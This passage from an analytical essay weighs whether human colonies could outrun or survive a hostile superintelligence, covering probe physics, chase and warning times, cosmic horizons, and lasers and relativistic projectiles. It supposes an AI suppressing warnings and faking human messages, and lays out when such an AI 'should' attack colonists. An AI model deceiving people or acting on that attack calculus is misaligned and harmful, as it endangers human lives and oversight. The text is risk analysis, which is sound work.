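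The paper's own formula gives much better odds for nearby galaxies. Even with ten times the dust, a probe to a galaxy 50 million light-years away, far outside the Local Group, would have about an 88% chance of arriving. The formula also assumes the dust will stay as dense as it is now, but cosmic expansion will thin it out during the flight. With this thinning included, probes on the longest flights would meet about a third as many dangerous grains. About three probes per galaxy would then be enough at the original dust density, and some tens of thousands at ten times that density.

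The assumed frontal area of 1 cm² is harder to justify. If the 5 kg antimatter probe were as dense as water, it would have to be 50 m long to expose only 1 cm² to the dust. The 35-tonne fission probe would have to be 18 km long even if it were solid uranium. A shorter, wider rocket would have more room for shielding but would also hit far more grains. Armstrong and Sandberg's claim that two probes per galaxy are enough at the lower speeds depends on that 1 cm² frontal area.

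### Dust and gas inside the galaxy

Space is much dustier between the stars of the Milky Way than between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that it might be impossible to launch probes straight from the Sun to other galaxies, and suggest launching them from staging points several thousand light-years outside the Milky Way. A probe chasing colonists to nearby stars couldn't avoid the dust this way.

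Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, calculated the damage to a gram-scale craft flying to Alpha Centauri at 0.2*c*. Each dust grain that hit the craft would heat a small spot until it evaporated, leaving a crater. Over the journey, dust would wear away about 0.5 to 1.5 mm of the front surface and melt material to a somewhat greater depth. Gas would do much less damage, especially to graphite, which conducts heat away quickly. Hoang and colleagues recommend a needle-shaped craft with 1 to 3 mm of graphite at the front.

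In their model, the volume of shield that a grain evaporates is proportional to the grain's energy. A grain at 0.5*c* has about 7.5 times as much energy as one at 0.2*c*, so the shield would lose roughly a centimetre on the way to Alpha Centauri and up to 3 m over 1,000 light-years. At 0.99*c* a grain has about 300 times as much energy as at 0.2*c*, and by the same reasoning the loss would be 15 to 50 cm on the way to Alpha Centauri and tens of metres over 1,000 light-years. For a needle 1 cm² across, that much graphite would weigh more than the rest of the antimatter probe. But the model only covers speeds up to 0.5*c*, and at 0.99*c* the energy would spread much deeper into the shield, so it might evaporate less.

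A single large grain is a bigger danger than this steady wear. Hoang and colleagues calculate that a grain more than 15 thousandths of a millimetre in radius would destroy their craft. If grain sizes near the Sun follow the standard pattern for the galaxy, the chance of hitting one on the way is about 1 in 10⁵⁰. But spacecraft and radar have found more large grains nearby than that pattern predicts. A model of dust around the solar system suggests that the craft would have about a 1% chance of hitting a grain more than 5 thousandths of a millimetre in radius. At 0.99*c*, a grain of that size would hit Armstrong and Sandberg's probe with the energy of a grenade. Their probe is wider, so its chance of hitting one would be about one in eight. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, since the model describes the plane in which the planets orbit, and Alpha Centauri lies outside it.

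Gas makes up about 99% of the matter between the stars, according to *Calculations of Particle Bombardment due to Dust and Charged Particles* (2023). *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft* (Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman, 2022) explains that this gas hits a fast craft as a beam of charged particles. At 0.2*c*, a few millimetres of shield stop the hydrogen nuclei. At 0.99*c*, each nucleus has about 300 times the energy and can pass through metres of material. On the way to Alpha Centauri, unshielded electronics would absorb at least 100 million joules of radiation per kilogram, while chips hardened for use in space typically tolerate about 10,000. A needle-shaped probe 50 m long could carry its replicator at the back, behind the rest of the craft. But it would have to keep pointing forwards, because turning sideways would expose 5,000 times as much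 area to the dust. *Electromagnetic forces on a relativistic spacecraft in the interstellar medium* (2017) describes how the galaxy's magnetic field and uneven dust impacts could turn a craft sideways.

All figures for dust impacts at very high speeds are extrapolations. According to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020), nobody has studied such impacts, because no machine can accelerate a whole grain to a large fraction of *c*, and no theory describes what happens when a grain hits a solid at that speed. The grain behaves more like a droplet of plasma than a bullet, so it is unclear whether a light shield would be enough or the craft would need a thick, heavy one.

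### Breakthrough Starshot

The most serious human attempt to design a probe this fast is Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016 with a pledge of $100 million. Lasers on Earth with a combined power of 100 gigawatts would push a sail a few metres wide for ten minutes, accelerating a gram-scale craft to 0.2*c*. The craft would reach Alpha Centauri in about 20 years. It would have no way of stopping, so it would photograph the system as it flew past and send the data home.

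Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* describes the project as abandoned and reports that most of the money never appeared. The project's executive director, Pete Worden, told the magazine that it was "on hold". Researchers had made the sail material only in pieces a few millimetres wide. They had combined tens of lasers in a laboratory, but the full design needs about 100 million. Kelvin Long, a physicist who worked on the project, thought a launch might be 30 or 40 years away.

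Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, replies that the project paused in 2024 after finishing its first phase, which was meant only to look for problems that would make the idea impossible. He says it found none. James Benford led Starshot's sail team for several years, so he has an interest in this verdict, but he rates the results at only level 2 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning the concept is worked out but has no experimental proof. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*, adds that the laser array is about five orders of magnitude beyond anything that exists, and that lasers must become a hundred to a thousand times cheaper.

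The two accounts disagree mainly about whether to call this a failure. Starshot's remaining obstacles are largely cost and manufacturing, which an AI that controlled Earth's industry would be in a good position to overcome. Benford's point about mass matters more for what an AI could do, because Starshot's 0.2*c* is for a craft of about a gram. Benford explains that in the cheapest design for a given mass, speed falls with the fourth root of the mass. If a one-gram craft could reach 0.2*c*, the same approach would give a 30-gram replicator about 0.085*c*, and the replicator would also need to stop.

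### Probe speed and front speed

Even very fast probes don't necessarily make for a fast expansion. If each probe stops at a star, builds new probes there and sends them to the next star, the edge of the settled region, or front, advances more slowly than the probes do. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) gives its speed as

*v* = *d*/(*d*/*v*ₚ + *T*),

where *d* is the length of each hop, *v*ₚ is the speed of the probes, and *T* is the time spent at each stop. With hops of 10 light-years at 0.99*c* and 31 years at each stop to dismantle a planet, a probe takes about 41 years to gain 10 light-years. The front therefore moves at only 0.24*c*.

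| Length of each hop | 0.5*c* probes, 31-year stops | 0.99*c* probes, 31-year stops | 0.99*c* probes, 500-year stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 0.20*c* | 0.24*c* | 0.02*c* |
| 100 light-years | 0.43*c* | 0.76*c* | 0.17*c* |
| 1,000 light-years | 0.49*c* | 0.96*c* | 0.66*c* |
| 10,000 light-years | 0.50*c* | 0.99*c* | 0.94*c* |

When hops are short, almost doubling the probes' speed barely speeds up the front, because the probes spend most of their time stopped. The 500-year stops in the last column match Freitas's replicator and would slow the front far more than any dust. The formula assumes that stars lie in a straight line exactly one hop apart. Real stars are not arranged this way, so the front would usually be somewhat slower.

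An AI could shorten the stops, because launching a few probes doesn't take a whole Dyson swarm. If it needed ten years at each star instead of 31, the front would move at about half the speed of light, with hops of 10 light-years at 0.99*c*.

An AI could avoid almost all of the stops by launching probes directly at every star it wanted, and its front would then move nearly as fast as the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg note that in empty space a distant target takes no more energy to reach than a near one, because the probe coasts most of the way. A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could supply the energy to send two of the 35-tonne fission probes to each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars in about 45 days. Fuel is the tighter limit, because those probes would need about 700 times as much uranium-235 as Mercury is likely to contain. The AI would have to use other fuels or let the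 first few thousand colonies launch the rest.

Dust is also a reason to avoid very long direct flights inside the galaxy, since the number of probes needed grows exponentially with distance. Suppose a probe met one fatal grain every 100 light-years on average. A direct flight of 1,000 light-years would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. If the probes stopped every 100 light-years to build replacements, three launches at each stop would usually be enough, but the front would slow from nearly 0.99*c* to 0.76*c*. An AI could accept the losses to expand faster, or stop more often to save energy. *Space races* likewise finds that expanding slowly nearby to gather resources for fast, distant flights is an effective strategy.

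These differences hardly matter for filling the whole galaxy. Centauri Dreams cites estimates of about 2 billion years at the speed of the Voyager spacecraft, 300 million years in a well-known argument by the physicist Frank Tipler, and 150,000 years for ships close to the speed of light. Even the longest of these is less than half the age of the Earth. But a front moving at 0.24*c* would take 83 years to reach a colony 20 light-years away, while a direct flight at 0.99*c* would take 20.

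### Which speeds to believe

There is good evidence that self-copying probes could travel at up to about 0.2*c*, if someone can build a replicator at all. A probe carrying a 30-gram replicator would need a mass of only about 5 kg to stop from that speed, even with fission's low exhaust speed. Freitas's 500-tonne machine would need a probe of about 80,000 tonnes, the weight of a large ship. Trips to nearby stars would require a few millimetres of shielding, and Starshot's researchers found no physical reason why a small craft couldn't reach 0.2*c*.

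A speed of 0.5*c* is plausible but less certain. It is at the upper limit of Hoang and colleagues' calculations, and a good fusion engine could stop a 30-gram replicator from that speed with about 20 kg of fuel. If replicators weighed tonnes, the probes would have to weigh hundreds or thousands of times as much as the replicators, but an AI with a Dyson swarm would still have enough energy to launch them.

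Speeds of 0.8*c* and above are conjecture. Nothing in known physics rules them out, and a superintelligence might find better engines and shields than anyone has thought of. But 0.8*c* needs either a nearly perfect fusion engine or antimatter, and 0.99*c* needs either antimatter in quantities nobody can make or a way of braking that nobody has tried. People who say that an AI would expand at "near light speed" usually assume it would have these technologies.

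Some of the uncertainty would be fairly easy to reduce. Particle accelerators can already produce hydrogen nuclei with the energies they would have at 0.99*c*, so researchers could fire them at samples of shielding and electronics now. Large dust detectors beyond the planets could count the rare heavy grains, for which estimates vary enormously. Whole grains are harder to test because no accelerator can bring them up to speed, but a fast spacecraft could fly into them instead. The next phase that Benford describes would start with laboratory tests of sails and experiments in orbit, followed by missions to the outer solar system. If later flights reached even 0.05*c*, their collisions with dust grains would test the damage models at speeds for which there are no data.

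The most useful experiment might be a small factory on the Moon that makes most of its own parts from local rock. It would give the first real evidence of how heavy a replicator has to be and how long it takes to copy itself. Those two numbers largely determine how much fuel a probe needs and how long it must stop at each star.

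## Whether a colony with a head start could be caught

Suppose a colony ship leaves the solar system at a speed *u*, and *T* years later a hostile AI sends a probe after it at a higher speed *v*. With speeds written as fractions of *c*, the ship is already *uT* light-years away when the probe sets out. The probe gains *v* − *u* light-years on it each year, so it catches the ship at a distance from the Sun of

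*d* = *Tuv*/(*v* − *u*)

light-years. A ship travelling at 0.1*c* with a head start of 100 years would be 10 light-years away when the chase began. A probe at 0.5*c* would catch it 125 years after the ship left home, and a probe at 0.99*c* after about 111 years. Even a beam of light would need 111 years. The AI needs to be faster than the colonists, but it gains little from being nearly as fast as light.

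The table shows how far from the Sun a ship with a 100-year head start gets before the probe catches it. A head start ten times as long makes each distance ten times as great.

| Speed of the ship | Probe at 0.2*c* | Probe at 0.5*c* | Probe at 0.99*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 20 light-years | 12.5 light-years | 11 light-years |
| 0.2*c* | Never caught in flight | 33 light-years | 25 light-years |
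| 0.5*c* | Never caught in flight | Never caught in flight | 101 light-years |
| 0.9*c* | Never caught in flight | Never caught in flight | 990 light-years |

A pursuer would need near-light speed only if the colonists were also travelling fast, which present technology does not allow. A ship moving at Voyager 1's speed would be about 54 billion km away after a century, and a probe launched then at a thousandth of the speed of light would catch it in six years. Ordinary rockets could reach a colony on Mars.

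Colonists can also reach their destination before the probes do. At 0.1*c*, a ship would arrive at Proxima Centauri after 42 years. Probes launched in year 100 would get there in year 104 at 0.99*c* or year 108 at 0.5*c*, so the settlers would have a little over 60 years there first. For a slow ship, going farther mostly means spending more of the head start in transit. If the settlers chose a star 10 light-years away, they would arrive in year 100 and have only 10 or 20 years before the probes came.

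The head start grows whenever the AI delays. If the AI spent a thousand years making sure it could trust its copies, the same ship could get 122 light-years from the Sun before a 0.99*c* probe caught it.

The AI might also delay in order to build something faster. *Space races* works out when this pays. A craft that waits *W* years to raise its speed from *v*₁ to *v*₂ still arrives earlier at a distance *L* if

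*L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *W*.

An AI with 0.5*c* probes would reach Proxima sooner by waiting for 0.99*c* probes only if they will be ready within about four years. For a colony 1,000 light-years away, it could wait up to 990 years. In another example from *Space races*, a group with most of a solar system's resources leaves at 0.83*c* for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A rival with fewer resources, which could manage only 0.55*c* at first, gathers energy from nearby stars before leaving and arrives after 214 years. To arrive first, the rival must gather energy for at least 7 years, but if it gathers for 40 it will be too late. Colonists who see no immediate pursuit therefore can't conclude that they have escaped.

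### How much warning a colony would get

The speed of the probes has a much larger effect on warning. Light from the launch reaches a colony at a distance *L* after *L* years, and the probes arrive after *L*/*v* years, so the longest warning the launch itself can give is

*L*(1/*v* − 1)

years.

| Speed of the probes | Colony 4.24 light-years away | Colony 100 light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 38 years | 900 years |
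| 0.5*c* | 4 years | 100 years |
| 0.8*c* | 1 year | 25 years |
| 0.99*c* | 16 days | 1 year |
| 0.999*c* | 37 hours | 5 weeks |

Increasing the speed from 0.5*c* to 0.99*c* roughly halves the journey time but cuts the warning time by a factor of about 100. Olson finds the same relationship on the scale of galaxies. When observers first see a civilisation begin to expand at speed *v*, its frontier has already covered a fraction *v*/*c* of the distance to them. At 0.99*c*, only a hundredth of the distance remains.

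A ship in flight gets a bit more warning because it is moving away. The crew of the 0.1*c* ship with a century's head start could see a 0.99*c* probe leave the Sun about 46 days before it reached them, and a 0.5*c* probe 14 years before.

All this assumes that someone is watching and that there is something to see. Armstrong and Sandberg think that probes this light would be hard to notice from another galaxy. Colonists at Proxima would have a much better view, and would almost certainly notice the Sun growing dimmer as a Dyson swarm was built around it. But the AI wouldn't need a swarm for a single attack, because one small antimatter probe takes so little energy. If it launched the probe with a laser, some of the beam would spill past the sail and shine towards the colony. A probe that braked with a rocket would also point its exhaust at the colony, but a weapon meant to crash into its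 target wouldn't brake.

A message from Earth might warn the colony earlier. If people had time to send one while the AI was taking over, it would reach Proxima in just over four years, and any time the AI then spent preparing its probes would give the colony more warning. An AI that expected this might stop the message, or keep sending reassuring news that appeared to come from humans.

### Escape over the event horizon

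The expansion of the universe could put very distant colonists permanently out of reach, because a probe can never get to a place that is beyond the event horizon when it sets out. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), this horizon exists only if the expansion is accelerating. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already beyond it, though astronomers can still see them as they were billions of years ago.

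A colony may still be within reach after expansion begins carrying it away from Earth faster than light. *Expanding Confusion*, a paper on common mistakes about cosmic horizons, points out that two points can separate faster than light without permanently losing contact. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains why. As a pursuer travels outward, expansion also carries it away from Earth, so it can overtake galaxies that are receding faster than light. Galaxies about 14.4 billion light-years away now recede at the speed of light, but the event horizon is farther out, at 16.5 billion light-years by Ord's figures, which differ slightly from Olson's.

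A head start can therefore save a ship that is slower than its pursuer, but only if the head start is enormous. If a ship travels at a steady 0.98*c* without stopping and a probe follows at 0.99*c*, the ship will never get farther than 0.98 × 16.5, or 16.17, billion light-years on the map that keeps galaxies at their present distances. A probe that left at the same moment could get 0.17 billion light-years farther. Each year of delay shortens the probe's reach by about one light-year, so the ship needs a head start of roughly 170 million years to stay ahead forever. If the head start were a thousand years, the probe would catch the ship after 97,000 light-years, about 4% of the way to Andromeda.

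Ord notes that holding a steady speed takes continuous thrust or regular stops to accelerate again. If both craft coasted, the ship would need a head start of about a billion years. The expansion of space reduces a coasting craft's momentum, and a kilogram moving at 0.99*c* has about 40% more momentum than one at 0.98*c*, so the probe would stay close to the speed of light for longer. Ord doesn't give these head starts, which are calculated from his account of the horizon.

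If the two craft are equally fast, the probe cannot catch the ship until the colonists stop to settle, and it then arrives *T* years after them. On very long journeys the delay is greater, because the expansion of the universe stretches the gap. By the time travellers moving at near light speed had passed half of the reachable galaxies, almost 30 billion years from now, a lead of 1,000 years would have grown to about 5,000 years.

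The probe fails to arrive only if the colonists' destination has moved out of reach before the probe launches. A thousand-year head start at nearly the speed of light gives the colonists a shell of space 1,000 light-years thick, at the edge of the reachable region, that the probe can't enter. This shell contains about 1,300 galaxies at the density of bright galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg use. Ord estimates that about three galaxies a year move out of reach, or 3,000 in a thousand years. The estimates differ mainly because Ord counts more galaxies, but both are in the thousands, out of billions of reachable galaxies.

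Colonists with a lead of 1,000 light-years would have to travel for about 290 billion years, some 20 times the present age of the universe, to settle in one of those galaxies. Ord calculates that the horizon around any isolated object will eventually level off at 17.3 billion light-years in ordinary distance. A gap of 1,000 light-years has to double 24 times to become that wide, and distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. If the colonists stopped at any galaxy along the way, a probe on the same course would reach them. Even with a head start of a million years, the journey would take about 170 billion years.

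Because the horizon closes in over time, it protects colonies better if the AI appears very late. According to *The expanding universe* (2017), an introduction to cosmology, anything now more than 92 million light-years away will be beyond the horizon when the universe is 100 billion years old. Ord writes that the Local Group will be cut off from all other galaxies after roughly 150 billion years. A hostile AI that appeared in the Milky Way after that could not affect colonies outside the Local Group, whatever technology it had.

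Readers of the forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* discussed whether settlers could separate much sooner. One suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions near the speed of light move apart at nearly 2*c*, so that no single disaster could reach them all. Another replied that relativity doesn't add speeds this way. Seen from one of the probes, the other's speed is

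(*u* + *v*)/(1 + *uv*),

so two probes that each leave home at 0.7*c* separate at 0.94*c*, and a signal can still pass between them. That reader had asked OpenAI's o3 model how long cosmic expansion would take to part them, and it answered about 20 billion years. On Ord's figures, the places they had reached would be out of contact after about 10 billion. Either way, the expansion of the universe offers no help for billions of years. The same discussion concluded that a disaster spreading at the speed of light would leave survivors only in a thin shell, always moving outward ahead of it.

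An AI's probes would be a little slower than light, which should make such a shell easier to maintain. But settlers who stop every 10 light-years to build new ships might advance at only 0.24*c*, even in ships that travel at 0.99*c*. After a thousand years their frontier would be 240 light-years out, and probes launched then, flying nonstop at 0.99*c*, would catch it at about 320 light-years. To stay ahead, some settlers would have to keep travelling without stopping to settle.

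The horizon may not exist. *Mapping the Cosmological Expansion* (2008) points out that nobody can be certain how the universe will expand. If dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, fades, the expansion could slow. Ord likewise says that there is some evidence against the standard model and that his limits might not hold if another model replaced it. Without acceleration, a pursuer could reach any place given enough time.

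### Leaving in an unknown direction

The calculations so far assume that the AI knows where the colonists went, but Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for escaping to the edge of the reachable universe relies on the AI not knowing. They consider the plan more plausible for a civilisation that already occupies several star systems, presumably because news of a departure would take years to spread. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) develop the idea in *Outrunning the law* and conclude that groups in conflict would most likely either flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light or expand everywhere at once.

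Hiding their direction would do little to help colonists escape beyond the event horizon. If the AI took a thousand years to work out which way they went, it would lose only those few thousand galaxies at the far edge. Colonists who settle around ordinary stars might gain no time, because the AI could send a probe to every star, and the probe sent to the right one would arrive as early as if the AI had known where they were. There are perhaps 15,000 stars within 100 light-years. Sending a 5 kg antimatter probe to each at 0.99*c* would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in 80 years, which a Dyson swarm would collect in less than a thousandth of a second.

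Secrecy is much more useful to a ship between the stars. When the AI looks for a ship 10 light-years away, it sees where the ship was about 10 years ago. If the ship has since changed its sideways speed by 1 km per second, after 11 years it will be about 350 million km from where the AI expected, more than twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A probe would have to find the ship and steer towards it while travelling at nearly the speed of light. Colonists who never stopped at a star, or who settled on a dark body between stars, might stay hidden for a long time, but they would have to live without sunlight and with little raw material.

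Secrecy also helps if the AI is reluctant to send out thousands of machines it can't supervise. *Space races* finds that when two groups can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can reach every target first, but that surprise changes this. The weaker group may do best to leave early and quietly, even with worse ships. Colonists fleeing an AI would nearly always be the weaker group.

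### Who would have such ships before the AI

A head start is possible only if people can build the ships before a hostile superintelligence appears. *How to Survive the End of the Universe* cites Armstrong and Sandberg's work as an optimistic model in which self-copying probes could set out at near-light speed a few hundred years from now. If superintelligence arrives this century, people would not yet have anything comparable.

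Ships for living people are also much harder to launch than probes. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes. Suppose it weighs 5,000 tonnes when it arrives and brakes with the engines they describe.

| Speed | Engine for stopping | Mass at launch | Energy to launch it, in years of humanity's present use |
|---|---|---|---|
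| 0.1*c* | Fusion | 16,000 tonnes | 12 |
| 0.5*c* | Fusion | 3.4 million tonnes | 78,000 |
| 0.99*c* | Antimatter | 530,000 tonnes | More than 500,000 |

These are rough calculations that ignore losses, and the figure for 0.99*c* includes making the antimatter. A rich and determined civilisation without advanced AI might just manage the ship at 0.1*c*. The faster ships need something like a Dyson swarm, which could launch even the 0.99*c* ship with a few seconds' output. But building a swarm in decades depends on machines that can mine a planet and copy themselves with almost no human help. Armstrong and Sandberg's designs assume artificial intelligence, among other technologies, and *Outrunning the law* assumes that future humans can copy some mental processes. The people best equipped to outrun an AI would therefore already have very capable AI of their own.

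The colonists might not need to bring their bodies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that, if human minds could run on computers, one gram of diamond could in principle store all the world's data and the minds of everyone in Britain. Colonists stored this way could travel in the same kind of probe as the AI and at the same speed, so the AI would lose its advantage in flight. But the technology to run human minds on computers might well arrive after superintelligence, and with its help.

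People could still get fast ships first if machines intelligent enough to run factories are much easier to build than superintelligence, or if early superintelligences are friendly and a hostile one appears only centuries later. Settlers might already live around many stars when the hostile AI appears. It could arise in any of their systems, so the settlements farthest from it would get the most warning, and Earth might not be among them.

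## Whether an AI would attack distant colonies and whether they could survive

A probe that catches up with a colony still has to destroy it, and the AI needs a reason to send the probe. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, argues that some colonies would survive because attacking them would be difficult and few attackers would have a reason to do it. He was responding to Thorstad, who doubted that settling space would reduce extinction risk enough to secure a long future, and to Ord, who says the risk from misaligned AI is almost completely correlated between planets.

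### The exchange between Rendall and titotal

An AI could attack fastest by radio, sending a copy of itself or some other harmful program at the speed of light. Rendall points out that somebody at the colony would have to pick up the signal and run the program. He expects some groups to leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or expressly to preserve humanity, and he expects many of them to cut off contact because they fear such attacks.

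He admits that the isolation would often fail. Twentieth-century totalitarian states couldn't stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be very good at tempting colonists to listen. But some colonies might have superintelligences of their own to guard them, and others might give up modern technology or lose it in a disaster. If there were enough settlements, only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

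The commenter titotal replied that an AI bent on killing everyone wouldn't need a recipient, since an automated killer probe is far easier to send over long distances than a human colony. Rendall answered by imagining ten settlements within the solar system, some of which had cut off contact. He thought an attacker would need "a strange set of motives" to go after the isolated ones, and that the distance would favour defenders who could see a probe coming. In titotal's view, an AI that could wipe out people on Earth could do the same on other planets, where life is much more fragile, and even a present-day spacecraft reaches Pluto in about ten years. On motive, titotal said one could equally ask why an AI would kill the isolated Sentinelese islanders in the Indian Ocean, since many of the answers, such as wanting all available matter for computers, also apply to Pluto.

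Within the solar system, titotal has the stronger argument. At 1% of the speed of light, a weapon would reach Pluto in about three weeks, and an AI that controlled Earth's industry could send thousands. Rendall's low-technology survivors are also implausible. He concedes that they couldn't detect a probe, and another reader, Kai Williams, doubted that anyone could live on another planet without technology at least as good as today's. Settlers on Mars with only Neolithic technology would suffocate, so any survivors would have to be technically advanced as well as isolated.

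A colony that blocks incoming signals would also miss any warning that people on Earth might send. To receive warnings, the colony could use a simple machine that records signals and prints them as text, with no connection to any other computer. That would keep out programs, but a printed message could still persuade the colonists to build what the AI wanted.

### Motives for killing a colony

A malevolent AI would hunt for survivors because it wants them dead or suffering, and it would keep searching long after the search had stopped bringing any other benefit. Rendall notes that such an attacker might prefer conquest, which could be worse than extinction. An AI might also kill everyone for what it regards as a good reason. Jordan Stone suggests in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that the most likely motive for releasing a weapon against a whole galaxy is a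 wish to end suffering on an enormous scale.

An indifferent AI would endanger people who live on something it can use. If it dismantled Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, colonists farther out would lose their sunlight even if the AI never attacked them, and only those with nuclear power would survive until it wanted their planet too. But a 5,000-tonne ship contains less than a ten-quadrillionth of Mercury's matter, so an AI that only wanted matter would have no reason to chase it or to search for hidden settlers. The danger to these people would come later, if the AI's expansion reached the place where they had settled.

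An AI that intends to stay in its home system may still fear that colonists will build a rival. Sandberg and Armstrong (2013), in *Hunters in the dark*, used game theory to analyse the "deadly probes" scenario, in which self-copying machines destroy other civilisations. A much simpler calculation shows what a home-bound AI would have to weigh. Let *r* be the chance that a colony left in peace produces a dangerous rival, *R* the chance that the survivors of a failed attack do so, and *k* the chance that an attack kills everyone. If the attack itself costs almost nothing, the AI should make it when

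(1 − *k*)*R* < *r*,

which is the same as *k* > 1 − *r*/*R*.

Suppose a colony left alone has a 10% chance of becoming dangerous, and survivors of an attack, who know they have an enemy, have a 90% chance. The AI should then attack only if it is at least 89% sure of killing everyone. It could easily be that sure if the colony were a town under one dome on Mars, but it might not be if the colonists were scattered among thousands of habitats. If the AI thought a peaceful colony had a 50% chance of becoming dangerous, it should attack whenever its chance of killing everyone was above 44%.

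The AI could avoid this gamble by preventing people from leaving. Once it controlled the home system, it could shoot down ships and destroy shipyards, which would take much less effort than fighting a settled colony years later. In the interview Wiblin and Harris published, Sandberg describes something similar for a civilisation that sleeps while the universe cools. It would want to stop newcomers from launching self-copying probes, and might drop a large asteroid on the newcomers instead of giving them rules to follow.

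A colony could be in danger even if the AI doesn't want to expand. If the AI stays home, the nearest colonies are in the most danger, because a rival from there could reach it soonest and the weapons it sends there need the least autonomy. Whether it would also attack a colony 1,000 light-years away depends on how much it cares about threats that can't arrive for a thousand years.

### Lasers and moving targets

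When Rendall asked his readers whether lasers could kill across interstellar distances, one of them, Arepo, cited an estimate that a laser is effective only up to about one light-second against anything that can react. Wiblin, drawing on an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, puts the range at millions of light-years. He says a civilisation that coordinated Dyson swarms across its whole galaxy could put 10³⁵ watts onto a planet in the next galaxy. At that power, the energy needed to blow the Earth apart would arrive in about a thousandth of a second (Wiblin says a few microseconds, which is too short).

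The two estimates are compatible because only one concerns targets that can dodge. If an AI in the solar system fired at a habitat near Proxima Centauri, its information about the habitat's motion would be about 8.5 years old when the beam arrived. If the habitat had changed its speed by just 1 metre per second at the start of that period, it would be about 270,000 km from where the AI expected. A mirror 1,000 km across could focus an infrared laser onto a spot about 100 km wide at Proxima Centauri, so the shot would almost certainly miss.

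The AI could respond by widening the beam. Suppose the habitat could have changed its speed by up to 1 metre per second. If the AI spread the full power of a Dyson swarm over everywhere the habitat might then be, the light would still be about 400,000 times as strong as sunlight on Earth. To dilute the beam to less than sunlight, the habitat would have to change its speed by about 1 km per second. An ordinary rocket can do that, though moving a town-sized habitat would take a lot of fuel. Mirrors would also help, and Arepo points out that a colony could shield its key sites with mirrors far smaller than the attacker's lens.

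Planets can't dodge, so an AI could predict the orbit of Mars, or of a planet at Proxima, years ahead and keep firing until nothing on the surface was alive. Millidge therefore advises a civilisation that fears attack to move out of fixed places and into billions of habitats on random, shifting orbits. Wiblin says this would make attacking it "like trying to punch holes in a fog", but that it protects only a mature civilisation spread over a galaxy. People living on Earth, Mars and a few other fixed objects would still be about as vulnerable as possible.

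### Projectiles that need no explosive

A projectile can carry sensors and correct its course on the way, so dodging is less effective against it. At these speeds it doesn't need a warhead. Its energy of motion is

*E* = (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

A 1 kg projectile at 0.5*c* carries about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules of kinetic energy, equal to 3.3 megatons of TNT or over 200 Hiroshima bombs. At 0.99*c* it would carry about 130 megatons. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs released roughly 100 million megatons, about as much energy as a 30,000-tonne projectile would carry at 0.5*c*. A Dyson swarm could supply the energy to launch that projectile in less than a hundredth of a second.

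Wiblin argues that such weapons still favour the defender, who only has to push them off course. How hard that is depends on the size of the target. Suppose a projectile is travelling at 0.5*c* and the defenders can push it sideways half an hour before it arrives, when it is 270 million km away. They must give it a sideways speed of about 30 cm per second to make it miss a habitat 1 km across, or 3.5 km per second to make it miss a planet the size of Earth. The projectile can also steer back, which takes little fuel if the target is the habitat and a lot if it is the planet.

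Stone's sequel, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, suggests surrounding star systems with fields of debris to destroy anything arriving at near light speed. A grain weighing less than a ten-thousandth of a milligram would hit a projectile at 0.5*c* with the energy of a grenade. But the fragments would keep coming at the same speed, so the debris must be far enough from the colony for them to spread out before they reach it. To put one such grain in front of every square centimetre of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, the colonists would have to grind up an asteroid about 50 km across. People with self-replicating machines might manage this in a few decades, but the first settlers couldn't.

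Wiblin's comparison of the energy needed for attack and defence also assumes that the two sides are equals. He imagines two civilisations that each control a galaxy and have nothing left to invent, so deflecting a projectile takes the defender less energy than the attacker used to accelerate it. A young colony might have only a few power stations, while the AI might have the power output of a star. In less than a thousandth of a second, that output could supply the energy to launch a million 1 kg projectiles at 0.5*c*. If the colonists stopped 99% of them, 10,000 would still get through.

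Distance helps people who can move. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg says that a missile fired at somebody on Mars would take months to arrive, which gives them time to get out of the way. A ship's crew could use that time, but most people in a city would have nowhere to go.

### Probes that brake

An AI that wants a colony's matter, or wants to be sure that nobody is left, has to send something that stops. Wiblin considers this the least promising form of attack, because a fleet crossing between galaxies and slowing down from near light speed would produce a bright exhaust that defenders could see for thousands of years. Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter probe would be much harder to spot. If it braked over a year, it would start about half a light-year away, and its engine would give off about 9 billion watts, as much as nine large nuclear reactors. Colonists would need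 very good telescopes to notice it, and would then have about six months to prepare. If the probe braked in a single day, it would be 365 times as bright, and they would have about 12 hours.

A probe that arrives with a mass of 30 grams can't fight a colony until it has built an industry, and colonists who find it in time could destroy it with very simple weapons. In the sequel, Stone therefore thinks self-replicating spacecraft may be easy to defend against, unless they start in uninhabited space and have time to grow.

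That exception covers most of space. An AI could send probes to an empty star a few light-years from the colony, or to the comets in the outer parts of the colony's own system, and build up overwhelming forces there before attacking. If a probe can turn a planet into a Dyson swarm in a few decades, as Armstrong and Sandberg calculate, the colonists would have to watch every neighbouring star and be ready to strike first. A settlement of a few thousand people probably couldn't do this, but a colony that had already built its own swarm and sent probes to the stars around it might do it fairly easily.

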